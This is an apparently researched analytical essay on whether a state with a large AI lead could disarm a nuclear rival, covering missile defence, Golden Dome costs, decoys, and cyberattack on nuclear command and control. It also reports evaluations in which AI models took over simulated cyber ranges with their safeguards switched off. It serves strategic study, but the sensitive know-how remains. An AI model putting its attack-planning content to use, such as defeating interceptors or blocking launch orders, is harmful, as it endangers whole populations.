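During the boost phase, the three to five minutes when a missile's engines are burning, the missile is a large, bright target, and a single hit can stop all its warheads. But an interceptor fired from land, sea or air usually has to be launched within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will hit the missile, so much of the interior of Russia and China is out of reach.

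In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This may give the defender time for more than one shot, but there is no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. All these objects appear as points of light to the sensor on an American interceptor until a few seconds before impact. The attacker could also set off a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres. This would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

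The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors have to be close to what they defend, so a battery can protect a city or a military base but not a country.

### From Israel to a continent

The rockets that Israel's Iron Dome is designed to stop are much easier to intercept than long-range missiles. They are simple, travel at about 1 kilometre per second and carry about 10 kilograms of explosive. A long-range missile's warhead travels at more than 7 kilometres per second. The continental United States is also several hundred times the size of Israel, so defending it would take a huge number of short-range batteries.

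Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a closer comparison. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, and about half of them failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets and did little damage. If a defence stopped 80 per cent of the 31 nuclear warheads left in the earlier example of a strike on China, about six would get through. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israel's record is no evidence that a defence of the United States would succeed.

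### What 44 interceptors can do

The United States has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California to defend its territory against long-range missiles. They work in the midcourse phase, and each releases a small vehicle that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. In 20 tests since 1999, they hit the target 11 times, or 55 per cent of the time. If the defender fires n interceptors at a warhead and each has an independent chance p of hitting it, the chance that they all miss is

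(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the defender fires four interceptors at a warhead and each has a 55 per cent chance of destroying it, the warhead has a 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, chance of getting through. But at four per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads. There would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 got through, and the defender would have no interceptors left for a twelfth.

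As with the attack on silos, it is generous to assume that failures are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a design fault or an unexpected decoy defeats every interceptor, while each interceptor's overall chance of hitting its target stays at 55 per cent. The chance that all four miss then rises from 4 to 21 per cent, and firing more interceptors cannot bring it below 20 per cent.

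Even 55 per cent probably overstates how well the system would work in a war. The testers timed the tests so that the sun would light up the target, and deliberately made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in orbit could reach missiles in the boost phase even deep inside Russia or China, but each one is within range only briefly. In the American Physical Society's calculations for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, an interceptor can reach missiles up to about 1,000 kilometres away in the time available. A circle of that radius covers only about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so nearly all the interceptors are out of range at any moment. Struhsaker, in *Golden Dome Space-Based Interceptors*, calls this the "absentee ratio".

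The Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns out in less than three minutes. The short burn roughly halves the distance an interceptor can cover, so each one protects about a quarter of the area and the defender needs about four times as many.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
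| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures hold only if every interceptor works, and they don't include defending Alaska or the northern parts of the other states. They also apply only to missiles from North Korea. Missiles launched from all over a large country would come within reach of different interceptors, so simply multiplying the figures would not give an estimate for Russia or China. Struhsaker cites an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that a robust defence against a full-scale attack by both countries would take at least 75,000 interceptors.

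### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a programme, now called Golden Dome, to defend the United States against every kind of missile attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes it as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from the late 1980s for swarms of small orbiting interceptors.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the system's space layer would have 7,800 interceptors but could engage only ten targets at once. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that this layer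 accounts for 70 per cent of the acquisition cost of just over $1 trillion. The interceptors would need regular replacement because atmospheric drag could bring them down within five years.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. He complains in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) that outsiders simply multiply the cost of older systems. Tom Karako of CSIS told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the budget office had to assume how many and what types of interceptors the system would need.

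The first stage, due by 2028, is much less ambitious than Trump's order. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, it will mostly connect existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike on America's leaders. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add new technology such as laser weapons. Destroying a missile in its boost phase from a few hundred kilometres away would take a laser of about 3 megawatts, 50 times as powerful as the one the US Navy is putting on some destroyers.

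Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April, and Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that the programme had committed most of its funding. Trump has asked for another $18 billion. Guetlein warned in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* that the programme would probably end without more money. He has also said he will drop the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. Democrats, who have questioned the programme's cost, take control of Congress in January.

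Testing of the space interceptors has just begun. Twelve companies won contracts worth up to $3.2 billion in total, and the first milestone covered components such as early software and propulsion systems. According to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, the Pentagon then dropped several companies for poor results. SpaceX lost its place in the software competition but is still competing to build hardware. The first flight demonstrations are due in 2027.

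### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker.

The ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's has been far worse for interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society estimated that a system able to stop ten Hwasong-15s, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. Another missile would cost the attacker about $20 million, so the defender would spend 500 to 900 times as much.

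Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could reverse the cost ratio between interceptors and missiles. He expects AI to automate most of the design, systems integration and production engineering that make aerospace products expensive. The leader's interceptors and satellites might become ten times cheaper or more, while the target, without comparable AI, would pay as much as before for its missiles. If interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would be worthwhile. The leader could afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit on a normal superpower's defence budget.

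As a rough check, the budget office's figure of about $700 billion for 7,800 interceptors works out to $90 million for each place in the constellation over 20 years. At that price, a constellation of 100,000 would cost $9 trillion, or $450 billion a year, nearly half of current American defence spending. Halving the cost would not be enough, but a tenfold reduction would bring it down to $45 billion a year, which the United States could afford.

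### Whether costs would fall tenfold

Pimpale's evidence on labour comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing what they sell, which includes materials, welding and assembly as well as engineering. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three.

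Pimpale replies that bought-in components would also get cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he attributes much of the difference to low production volumes. A manufacturer building 100,000 interceptors would already have very low research costs per interceptor, so AI could save less.

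Launching interceptors into orbit is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Albon (2025) reported in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* that the interceptors themselves are the main expense. Launch made up about two-fifths of the cost in the American Physical Society's estimate, and launch prices have since fallen to roughly a tenth of what the estimate assumed. Each interceptor in the Society's design weighs about 600 kilograms, including the equipment that supports it in orbit. Launching 100,000 of them would take 600 flights of SpaceX's Starship if the rocket can carry 100 tonnes, as Elon Musk says it can. Replacing them every five years would take 120 flights a year.

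The best evidence that costs could fall tenfold is SpaceX's Starlink network. Mass production and cheap launch have brought its cost to about $3 million per tonne for satellites and launch together, compared with the $32 million to $54 million assumed for interceptors. But no Pentagon programme has made similar savings on a whole system, and an internet network can tolerate failures that a missile defence cannot. Even at Starlink's cost per tonne, defending against a group of Hwasong-15s would cost about 50 times as much as the missiles themselves. If AI cut costs another tenfold, the defence would cost about five times as much as the missiles, which a much richer leader might be willing to pay.

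Pimpale's example also compares one $100,000 interceptor with one missile. If the interceptors were in orbit, the leader would need 1,600 of them for each additional Hwasong-18 in a salvo. At $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million, eight times as much as a $20 million missile.

His argument works better for interceptors on the ground, which don't drift out of range. Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and the defender fires four interceptors at each object. At today's $70 million per interceptor, this would cost $2.8 billion. At $100,000 each, it would cost $4 million, a fifth of the missile's price. The attacker would need about 50 convincing objects per missile to make the interceptors cost as much as the missile.

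### Testing, decoys and the target's own AI

AI can speed up design more easily than testing, and Pimpale concedes that experiments would eventually limit progress. To be 95 per cent confident that an interceptor works at least 95 per cent of the time, engineers would need 59 successful tests in a row. At the current system's pace of 20 tests in 25 years, that would take more than 70 years. A leader in AI with cheaper interceptors could test far more often, but it would still have to guess which decoys its rival would use.

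AI might help tell warheads from decoys by combining radar and infrared data. It would have less useful data if the target hid the warhead inside a balloon or had never flown the decoy where the leader could watch it. Boost-phase interception happens before missiles release the balloons, but the target can launch decoy rockets alongside the real ones, make its missiles swerve, or shoot down some of the interceptors beforehand.

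The target can also use AI. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China in AI at seven months. If AI halved the cost of weapons every year, a target seven months behind would pay only about 1.5 times as much as the leader for the same item. A tenfold cost difference would require a lead of more than three years. The target has also already paid for its existing missiles.

Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, which predates Pimpale's article but contains a reply to his kind of argument. Grego and her colleagues point out that civilian engineers usually work on a fixed problem, whereas missile defence faces opponents who change the problem in response. They add that a defence gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but gives rivals an immediate reason to build more weapons. Pimpale expects the leader's AI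 to adapt faster, but decoy balloons, like metal mesh over roads, are cheap and work without AI.

### Ways around the interceptors

A state can also retaliate with weapons that avoid these defences. Russia has announced several, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Interceptors designed to hit missiles in space could not stop it. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres per hour, it would take about four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, but retaliation does not have to be quick.

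Russia is also developing hypersonic gliders and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glider by first sending it into orbit. A state could also fire short-range missiles from ships near the American coast. Golden Dome aims to stop cruise missiles and gliders too, which would require additional kinds of interceptors.

These weapons help the target only if it has them before the attack and they survive it. A torpedo can be destroyed in port, just as a missile can be destroyed in its silo. But even a few hidden ones would force the leader to search for underwater drones as well as submarines.

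### A full salvo or what is left of one

If a leader in AI strikes first, its missile defence has to deal only with the weapons that survive. Analysts often dismiss missile defence because it could not stop all of Russia's or China's missiles, but that is the wrong test in this case. The next table shows how many warheads would get through on average if the United States spread its 44 interceptors evenly over everything it saw and each interceptor had an independent 55 per cent chance of a hit.

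| Warheads launched by the survivors | Get through with no decoys | Get through with nine convincing decoys each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 31 | 10.7 | 28.6 |

If no decoys were used, the same 44 interceptors could almost certainly stop five warheads, but would let through about a third of the warheads in an attack of 31. With nine decoys per warhead, they would stop an average of only 2.4 warheads in every row of the table. Decoys that survive the attack on the arsenal can be as effective as they were before it, even if few missiles are left.

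The surviving force may also not be small. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would do much better than the current system. They could engage about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together from one area, at 1,600 interceptors per missile, or 28 if the leader allowed 30 seconds to decide. Either number would in principle be enough for one submarine's 16 missiles, but far too few for a salvo of several hundred from the same region.

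Damage to the target's communications could help the defender too. Fresh interceptors move into range after about 200 seconds, so the defender can treat missiles launched further apart than that as separate attacks. A constellation of 1,600 interceptors could then counter ten Hwasong-18s, compared with the 16,000 needed if all ten were launched together. Scattered truck crews who had lost contact with each other might well launch this far apart, but a submarine can fire all its missiles within a few minutes without coordinating with other launchers.

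## Whether the order to retaliate could be blocked

A leader in AI that cannot destroy or intercept all of the target's missiles might still stop the order to fire them by attacking the target's nuclear command and control. It could do this instead of destroying the missiles, or to gain time while it destroys them.

### The path of an order

The American system is the best documented. Early-warning satellites spot a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Computers already do much of the assessment of these signals, as Austin Long of MIT explains in the Federation of American Scientists report. Officers then brief the president, who can consult a reference binder called the Black Book. If the president orders an attack and confirms his identity with a code, the military sends the launch crews a short coded message. The crews compare it with codes in a safe,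 and at least two people have to act together to launch.

| Stage | Main route | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Infrared satellites | Ground radars, detectors of nuclear explosions |
| Decision | The president | The vice-president and 17 further successors |
| Sending the order | Command centres on the ground | Mobile and airborne command posts |
| Carrying the order | Landlines and satellites | Several radio bands |
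| Launching land-based missiles | Crews in underground capsules | Aircraft that can launch them by radio |

The network contains more than 150 systems, according to Nikita Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would not help much against these, because they are hard to reach rather than hard to find. Airborne command posts are easier to destroy but harder to track. Because the Earth curves, a ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres only from within about 400 kilometres.

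Old equipment offers some protection too. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relays launch orders. The system had no internet connection, so nobody could break into it over the internet. But old equipment also fails. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said that it could still have launched them from the air.

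### Delay and prevention

The Wyoming fault blocked one route for launch orders but left another open. To prevent retaliation altogether, an attacker would have to block every route to every surviving weapon and keep them all blocked. Delaying an order is much easier, but a delay only helps if the attacker uses it to destroy the weapons before the order arrives. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy describes cyberattack as a way to gain time to find submarines and mobile launchers.

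How much a delay helps the attacker depends on the weapon it is trying to destroy. If the attacker's missiles are already in flight, a half-hour delay may be enough to stop the target from launching its silo-based missiles on warning. Missile trucks and submarines take longer to find. The table below assumes that 80 missile trucks have left their garrisons and that the attacker can destroy half of those remaining every six hours, which is an invented and very high rate. For submarines, it uses Stefanick's calculation for ten attack submarines searching a known area for five missile submarines.

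| Time without orders | Trucks left out of 80 | Chance of having found a given submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 76 | 0.03% |
| 1 day | 5 | 1.6% |
| 1 week | Almost certainly none | 11% |

Blocking all communications for a week would be extremely difficult, and most of the submarines would probably still be hidden at the end of it. Their crews could fire once an order got through.

China may be more exposed to a delay than the United States or Russia. It keeps most of its warheads in storage, so its troops would need orders to fit them to missiles as well as orders to fire. That gives an attacker more messages to interrupt.

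### AI and cyberattack in 2026

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and the hardest to assess. The best public evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. In April, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model became the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that the institute, a British government body, estimated would take a human 20 hours. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10, though no one was defending either range.

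On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

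Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra averaged 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the skill that would matter most to an attacker who must stay hidden inside a military network, Astra scored 52 per cent, only one point higher than Sol.

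The strongest result so far came in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the range, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

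The range was still easier to attack than a defended network. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a faulty router setting let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The results also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

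### From a test range to a launch network

Zero Energy ran on Windows, which anyone can buy, take apart and practice attacking. A launch network may use equipment that exists nowhere else, has no connection to the internet and appears in no public manual. It also has many separate parts. Taking over one research network counts as complete success on the range, but in a war, taking over one network might block only one of the routes by which an order reaches a missile crew.

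Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, take the threat more seriously. Writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they argue that AI makes it easy to try thousands of solutions to a problem, as long as each one is easy to check. They fear that an adversary could find ways to stop the United States from responding to an attack, and do so faster than the United States can modify its forces. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but point out that a state with one would keep it secret.

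Whether an AI could find a way to block the order depends heavily on how easily it can test its attacks. A program can test a thousand attacks on a browser in an afternoon because it has a copy of the browser. It cannot do this with a Russian launch network unless spies have stolen enough of the design to build a copy. An AI lead would therefore be much more dangerous when combined with good espionage.

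Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009, shows that malware can reach systems with no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB stick, and its makers reportedly had similar centrifuges to practise on. Even so, it seems to have wrecked only about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges over months, and Iran kept enriching uranium.

An attacker trying to block a launch order would face further difficulties:

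- **Staying inside.** The attacker needs access at the moment of the strike, so it probably has to break in long before. If the defenders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering an intrusion each month, the chance that intrusions into ten separate systems all survive six months is less than 5 per cent.
- **Looking like a first strike.** A government that finds an intruder in its launch network cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to attack. In a crisis it might disperse its forces, or fire.
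- **Testing.** Trying the attack on the real network could itself look like the start of a war. The attacker has to rely on a model of the network, and the model is only as good as the attacker's intelligence about it.

The United States has shown interest since at least 2014 in stopping missiles before they take off, an approach called "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that this approach worked against North Korean missile tests, but gives no evidence, and new missiles often fail without sabotage. Sabotaging a test would also be much easier than disabling a whole arsenal, because a saboteur who fails can try again at the next test.

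### The defender's AI

The target can use AI to look for flaws in its own networks, and it can examine the real equipment. When the AI Security Institute had several models test its own systems, all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. One basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity, which suggests that a defender relying on ordinary products could miss an intruder. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, although nuclear uses of AI were clearly not its priority.

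AI could also help an order get through after an attack. Long suggests using it to reroute messages when the usual paths are down. Engineers developed early packet switching, the method that now carries internet traffic, for the same purpose.

A lead of a few months may matter more for blocking the order than for missile defence, where the leader would need years to gain a large cost advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out months apart, but one failed at Zero Energy every time and the other always succeeded. A leader might briefly be able to find security flaws that its rival's models miss. The rival could respond by disconnecting systems it cannot secure and falling back on older radios or written instructions, though this would make its peacetime communication slower and less reliable.

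### Killing the people who decide

Strategists use the term "decapitation" for an attack on a country's leadership. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state's leaders may have left instructions for what to do after their deaths.

Decapitation also makes coercion harder. A leader making a demand needs someone in the target's government who can accept it and then order the missile crews to stand down. If the attack kills or isolates the target's leaders, nobody may be left with the authority to do either.

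Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the British state. The letters stay sealed on board unless that happens, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving the choice to the commander.

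Destroying London and every transmitter in Britain would not cancel the prime minister's letter of instructions aboard the submarine. But the commander has to judge from under the sea whether the state still exists, and a cyberattack that silenced British broadcasts and naval radio at the same time could make a damaged country look like a destroyed one. British crews reportedly need no code from ashore to fire, so the crew is the main protection against a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

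The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, in the 1980s, and a Russian general said in 2011 that it was still in service. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, while Long calls it semi-automated. In the journalist David Hoffman's account, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order as they flew over the country.

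An attacker who cut the high command's links to block a retaliation order would fulfill one of Perimeter's conditions. If a false report of explosions and a breakdown in communications each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of happening on any day of a crisis, both would happen together on one day in a million. Cutting the communications would raise that risk to one in 1,000, because only the false report would still be needed. The officers in the bunker would then be the last safeguard. In quieter times, Perimeter may make war less likely, since leaders who trust it have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

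Long thinks that a ruler who trusts neither a successor nor the generals might build an AI that imitates his judgement to decide, after his death, whether to retaliate. Nobody knows whether the AI would decide as the ruler would have. Long places this idea at the extreme end of the risks he considers.

**Delegated authority.** A government can also let military commanders decide whether to retaliate if they lose contact with it. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. Long writes that the Soviet Union built Perimeter instead because it had no clear line of succession and too little trust between its civilian leaders and its military to delegate in this way.

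Giving more commanders the authority to launch makes retaliation harder to block, but it also raises the risk of a wrongful launch. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of silencing any one commander has only a 35 per cent chance of silencing all ten. But if each commander has a one in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake or without good cause, the annual risk with ten commanders is about one in 1,000. Electronic locks that need a code from higher command reduce this risk, but they also give the attacker another message to block.

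### Silence from the capital

A nuclear-armed crew that loses contact with its capital may still retaliate, because the silence can persuade it that war has begun. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain believed that war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. Historians dispute how close he came to firing.

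To predict what would follow a successful blackout, an analyst would need to know each crew's orders for hours or days without contact. Nuclear states keep most of those orders secret, and the British letters are secret even from the officers who carry them.

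## Combining the requirements against a target that adapts

A disarming strike succeeds only if every part of it works at the same time. Pimpale lists six requirements. The attacker has to stop the target from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, defend against whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would have only a 53 per cent chance of meeting all six. To have a 95 per cent chance overall, it would need a chance of just over 99 per cent on each.

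This calculation is crude because the requirements are not all alike. Missile defence is a backup for the other steps, and the taboo is a matter of political will. Counting the warheads that would be left is more informative.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The attack comes without warning and destroys every bomber on the ground and every submarine in port. The table lists the target's other forces.

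| Weapon | Number | Warheads on each | Chance of destroying each one | Average warheads left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 200 | 1 | 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| Mobile launchers | 100 | 1 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| Submarines at sea | 2 | 48 | 90% | 9.6 | 81% |
| All | | | | 18.6 | 1 in 12,000 |

These probabilities are generous to the attacker, given the evidence in "Whether submarines at sea could be found" and "Whether missiles on land could be destroyed before launch". The attack destroys more than 95 per cent of the 396 warheads, but almost never all of them. The most common mistake in this step is to conclude that the whole plan would probably work because 98, 95 and 90 per cent are each high.

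Now suppose the attacker's missile defence stops 80 per cent of the surviving warheads, which is optimistic by the standards of "Whether missile defence could stop the survivors". An average of 3.7 warheads still get through, and the chance that none does is about 13 per cent. The average is 1.8 if the attacker sinks both submarines and 11.4 if one escapes.

Finally, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a warning gets through and the target fires half its silo missiles before the attack arrives. ("Whether the order to retaliate could be blocked" covers the evidence on this.) The average number of warheads that arrive rises to 5.7. The chance that none arrives falls only slightly, to 12 per cent, but if the warning gets through, about 23 arrive.

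### Independent and shared failures

This calculation, like the earlier ones for silos and interceptors, treats failures as independent, but a new kind of decoy might fool the attacker's software everywhere at once.

At the opposite extreme, the attacker destroys either all the weapons of a given type or none of them. It has a 98 per cent chance of destroying all the silo missiles, a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers and a 90 per cent chance of sinking both submarines. The average number of surviving warheads is still 18.6, but the chance that none survive rises from 1 in 12,000 to 84 per cent. In the other 16 per cent of cases at least 96 survive, and even a defence that stopped 80 per cent of them would let through at least 19.

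The truth is probably somewhere in between, so an attacker that knows only its chance of destroying each weapon cannot tell whether destroying them all is likely or almost impossible.

The strike and the missile defence backing it up can also fail for the same reason. If the same AI system finds launchers and tells warheads from decoys, the target might defeat both the strike and the defence by exploiting one weakness it has discovered. The defence would also face the most missiles when the strike had gone worst. Interceptors that could stop four warheads out of five might not stop 38 out of 48, even though the proportion is about the same.

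### How large the prize would have to be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple condition for when a first strike would be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the strike neutralises the target's arsenal before it can retaliate, V the value of the prize, D the attacker's loss if the strike fails, and I the cost of the investment. Striking is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I on average. Waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan counts as zero. The two are equal when

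V = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

With D at 100 and I at zero, the prize must exceed 5.3 if the strike has a 95 per cent chance of success. At the 13 per cent chance in the worked example, it must exceed about 670, nearly seven times the loss from a failed strike, and it is hard to think of a demand worth that much.

The formula counts one arriving warhead as the same failure as fifty, so it is too strict for a government that would accept some retaliation (see the next section, "How much retaliation a leader would accept").

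The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. If the leader instead thinks that waiting carries a 50 per cent chance of a war worth −100 to it, waiting is worth −50. At p = 0.95, a strike is then better than waiting even with no prize. At p = 0.13, the required prize falls from 670 to about 285.

Tan mainly studies the race to build AGI, in which a catastrophe would hit both competitors no matter who caused it. The harm therefore counts equally against racing and waiting, so it doesn't affect either competitor's choice. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that waits survives. But when both governments expect war, the fear of nuclear war restrains them less, so the crisis resembles the AGI race more than ordinary deterrence.

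### A plan that nobody can test

The leader would have to estimate p without trying the whole plan. It could test missiles and interceptors separately. It could partly check its submarine tracking by predicting where each boat was and seeing whether the boat returned to port when expected. But as Sam Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview, nobody can test an attack on every submarine at once.

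This limits how much confidence a better AI system can provide. Suppose a model of the attack gives a 95 per cent chance of success, but there is a one-in-five chance that the model is wrong in a way that would make the attack fail. The chance of success is then 76 per cent, and the required prize rises from 5.3 to about 32. Running the same simulation more times would not reduce the chance that the model is wrong.

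In their reply to Lieber and Press, Blair and Yali call the risk that a first strike fails in unexpected ways "irreducible".

China's history suggests that a fairly small risk of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and finds that retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) calls the underlying strategy "first strike uncertainty". China tries to keep an attacker from being confident of complete success, although the uncertainty still has to be high enough to deter.

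Tan's formula shows why this can work. A single submarine with a 10 per cent chance of escaping keeps p at or below 90 per cent if there is no missile defence. The prize must then exceed 11, more than twice what the disputed island was worth to the leader. But the fact that neither superpower attacked China is weak evidence that this uncertainty deterred them, since they may not have wanted a war anyway.

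### When the target reacts

So far the target has done nothing to prepare. Suppose it now sends two more submarines to sea and moves its launchers out of their garrisons, which cuts the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 80 per cent. The next table shows a few rounds of competition, leaving out the chance of a launch on warning. The last column uses Tan's formula with D at 100 and I at zero.

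| Situation | Average warheads that arrive | Chance that none arrives | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack, defence stops 80% | 3.7 | 13% | 670 |
| Target disperses its forces | 8.6 | 0.5% | About 20,000 |
| Leader improves its defence to 95% | 2.2 | 20% | 400 |
| Target's decoys cut the defence back to 80% | 8.6 | 0.5% | About 20,000 |

The target has built no new warheads. Dispersal only slightly more than doubles the number that arrive, but it makes the leader about 27 times less likely to succeed completely. The leader can more than undo this by improving its defence, so the result depends on which side improved last before the crisis.

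The target may also have allies. If China attacked the United States, NATO's treaty would commit Britain and France to respond, though Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether they would. Each country keeps at least one submarine at sea. Adding two submarines, each with a 10 per cent chance of escaping, would cut the 13 per cent in the first row to 11 per cent.

### Two to five years

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then, AI systems can do almost all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China has a significant lead. Russia appears mostly as a target because it has no significant AI industry.

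His two to five years of preparation begin once the leader has a sufficient lead, but he does not say how large that lead must be. He also allows three to five years to build the missile defence his plan depends on, so the two-year estimate is plausible only if the leader has started building the defence before it gains the lead. If China were the leader, it would probably also need many more warheads. Lieber and Press's simulated attack on Russia used 2,890 warheads, more than four times China's stockpile.

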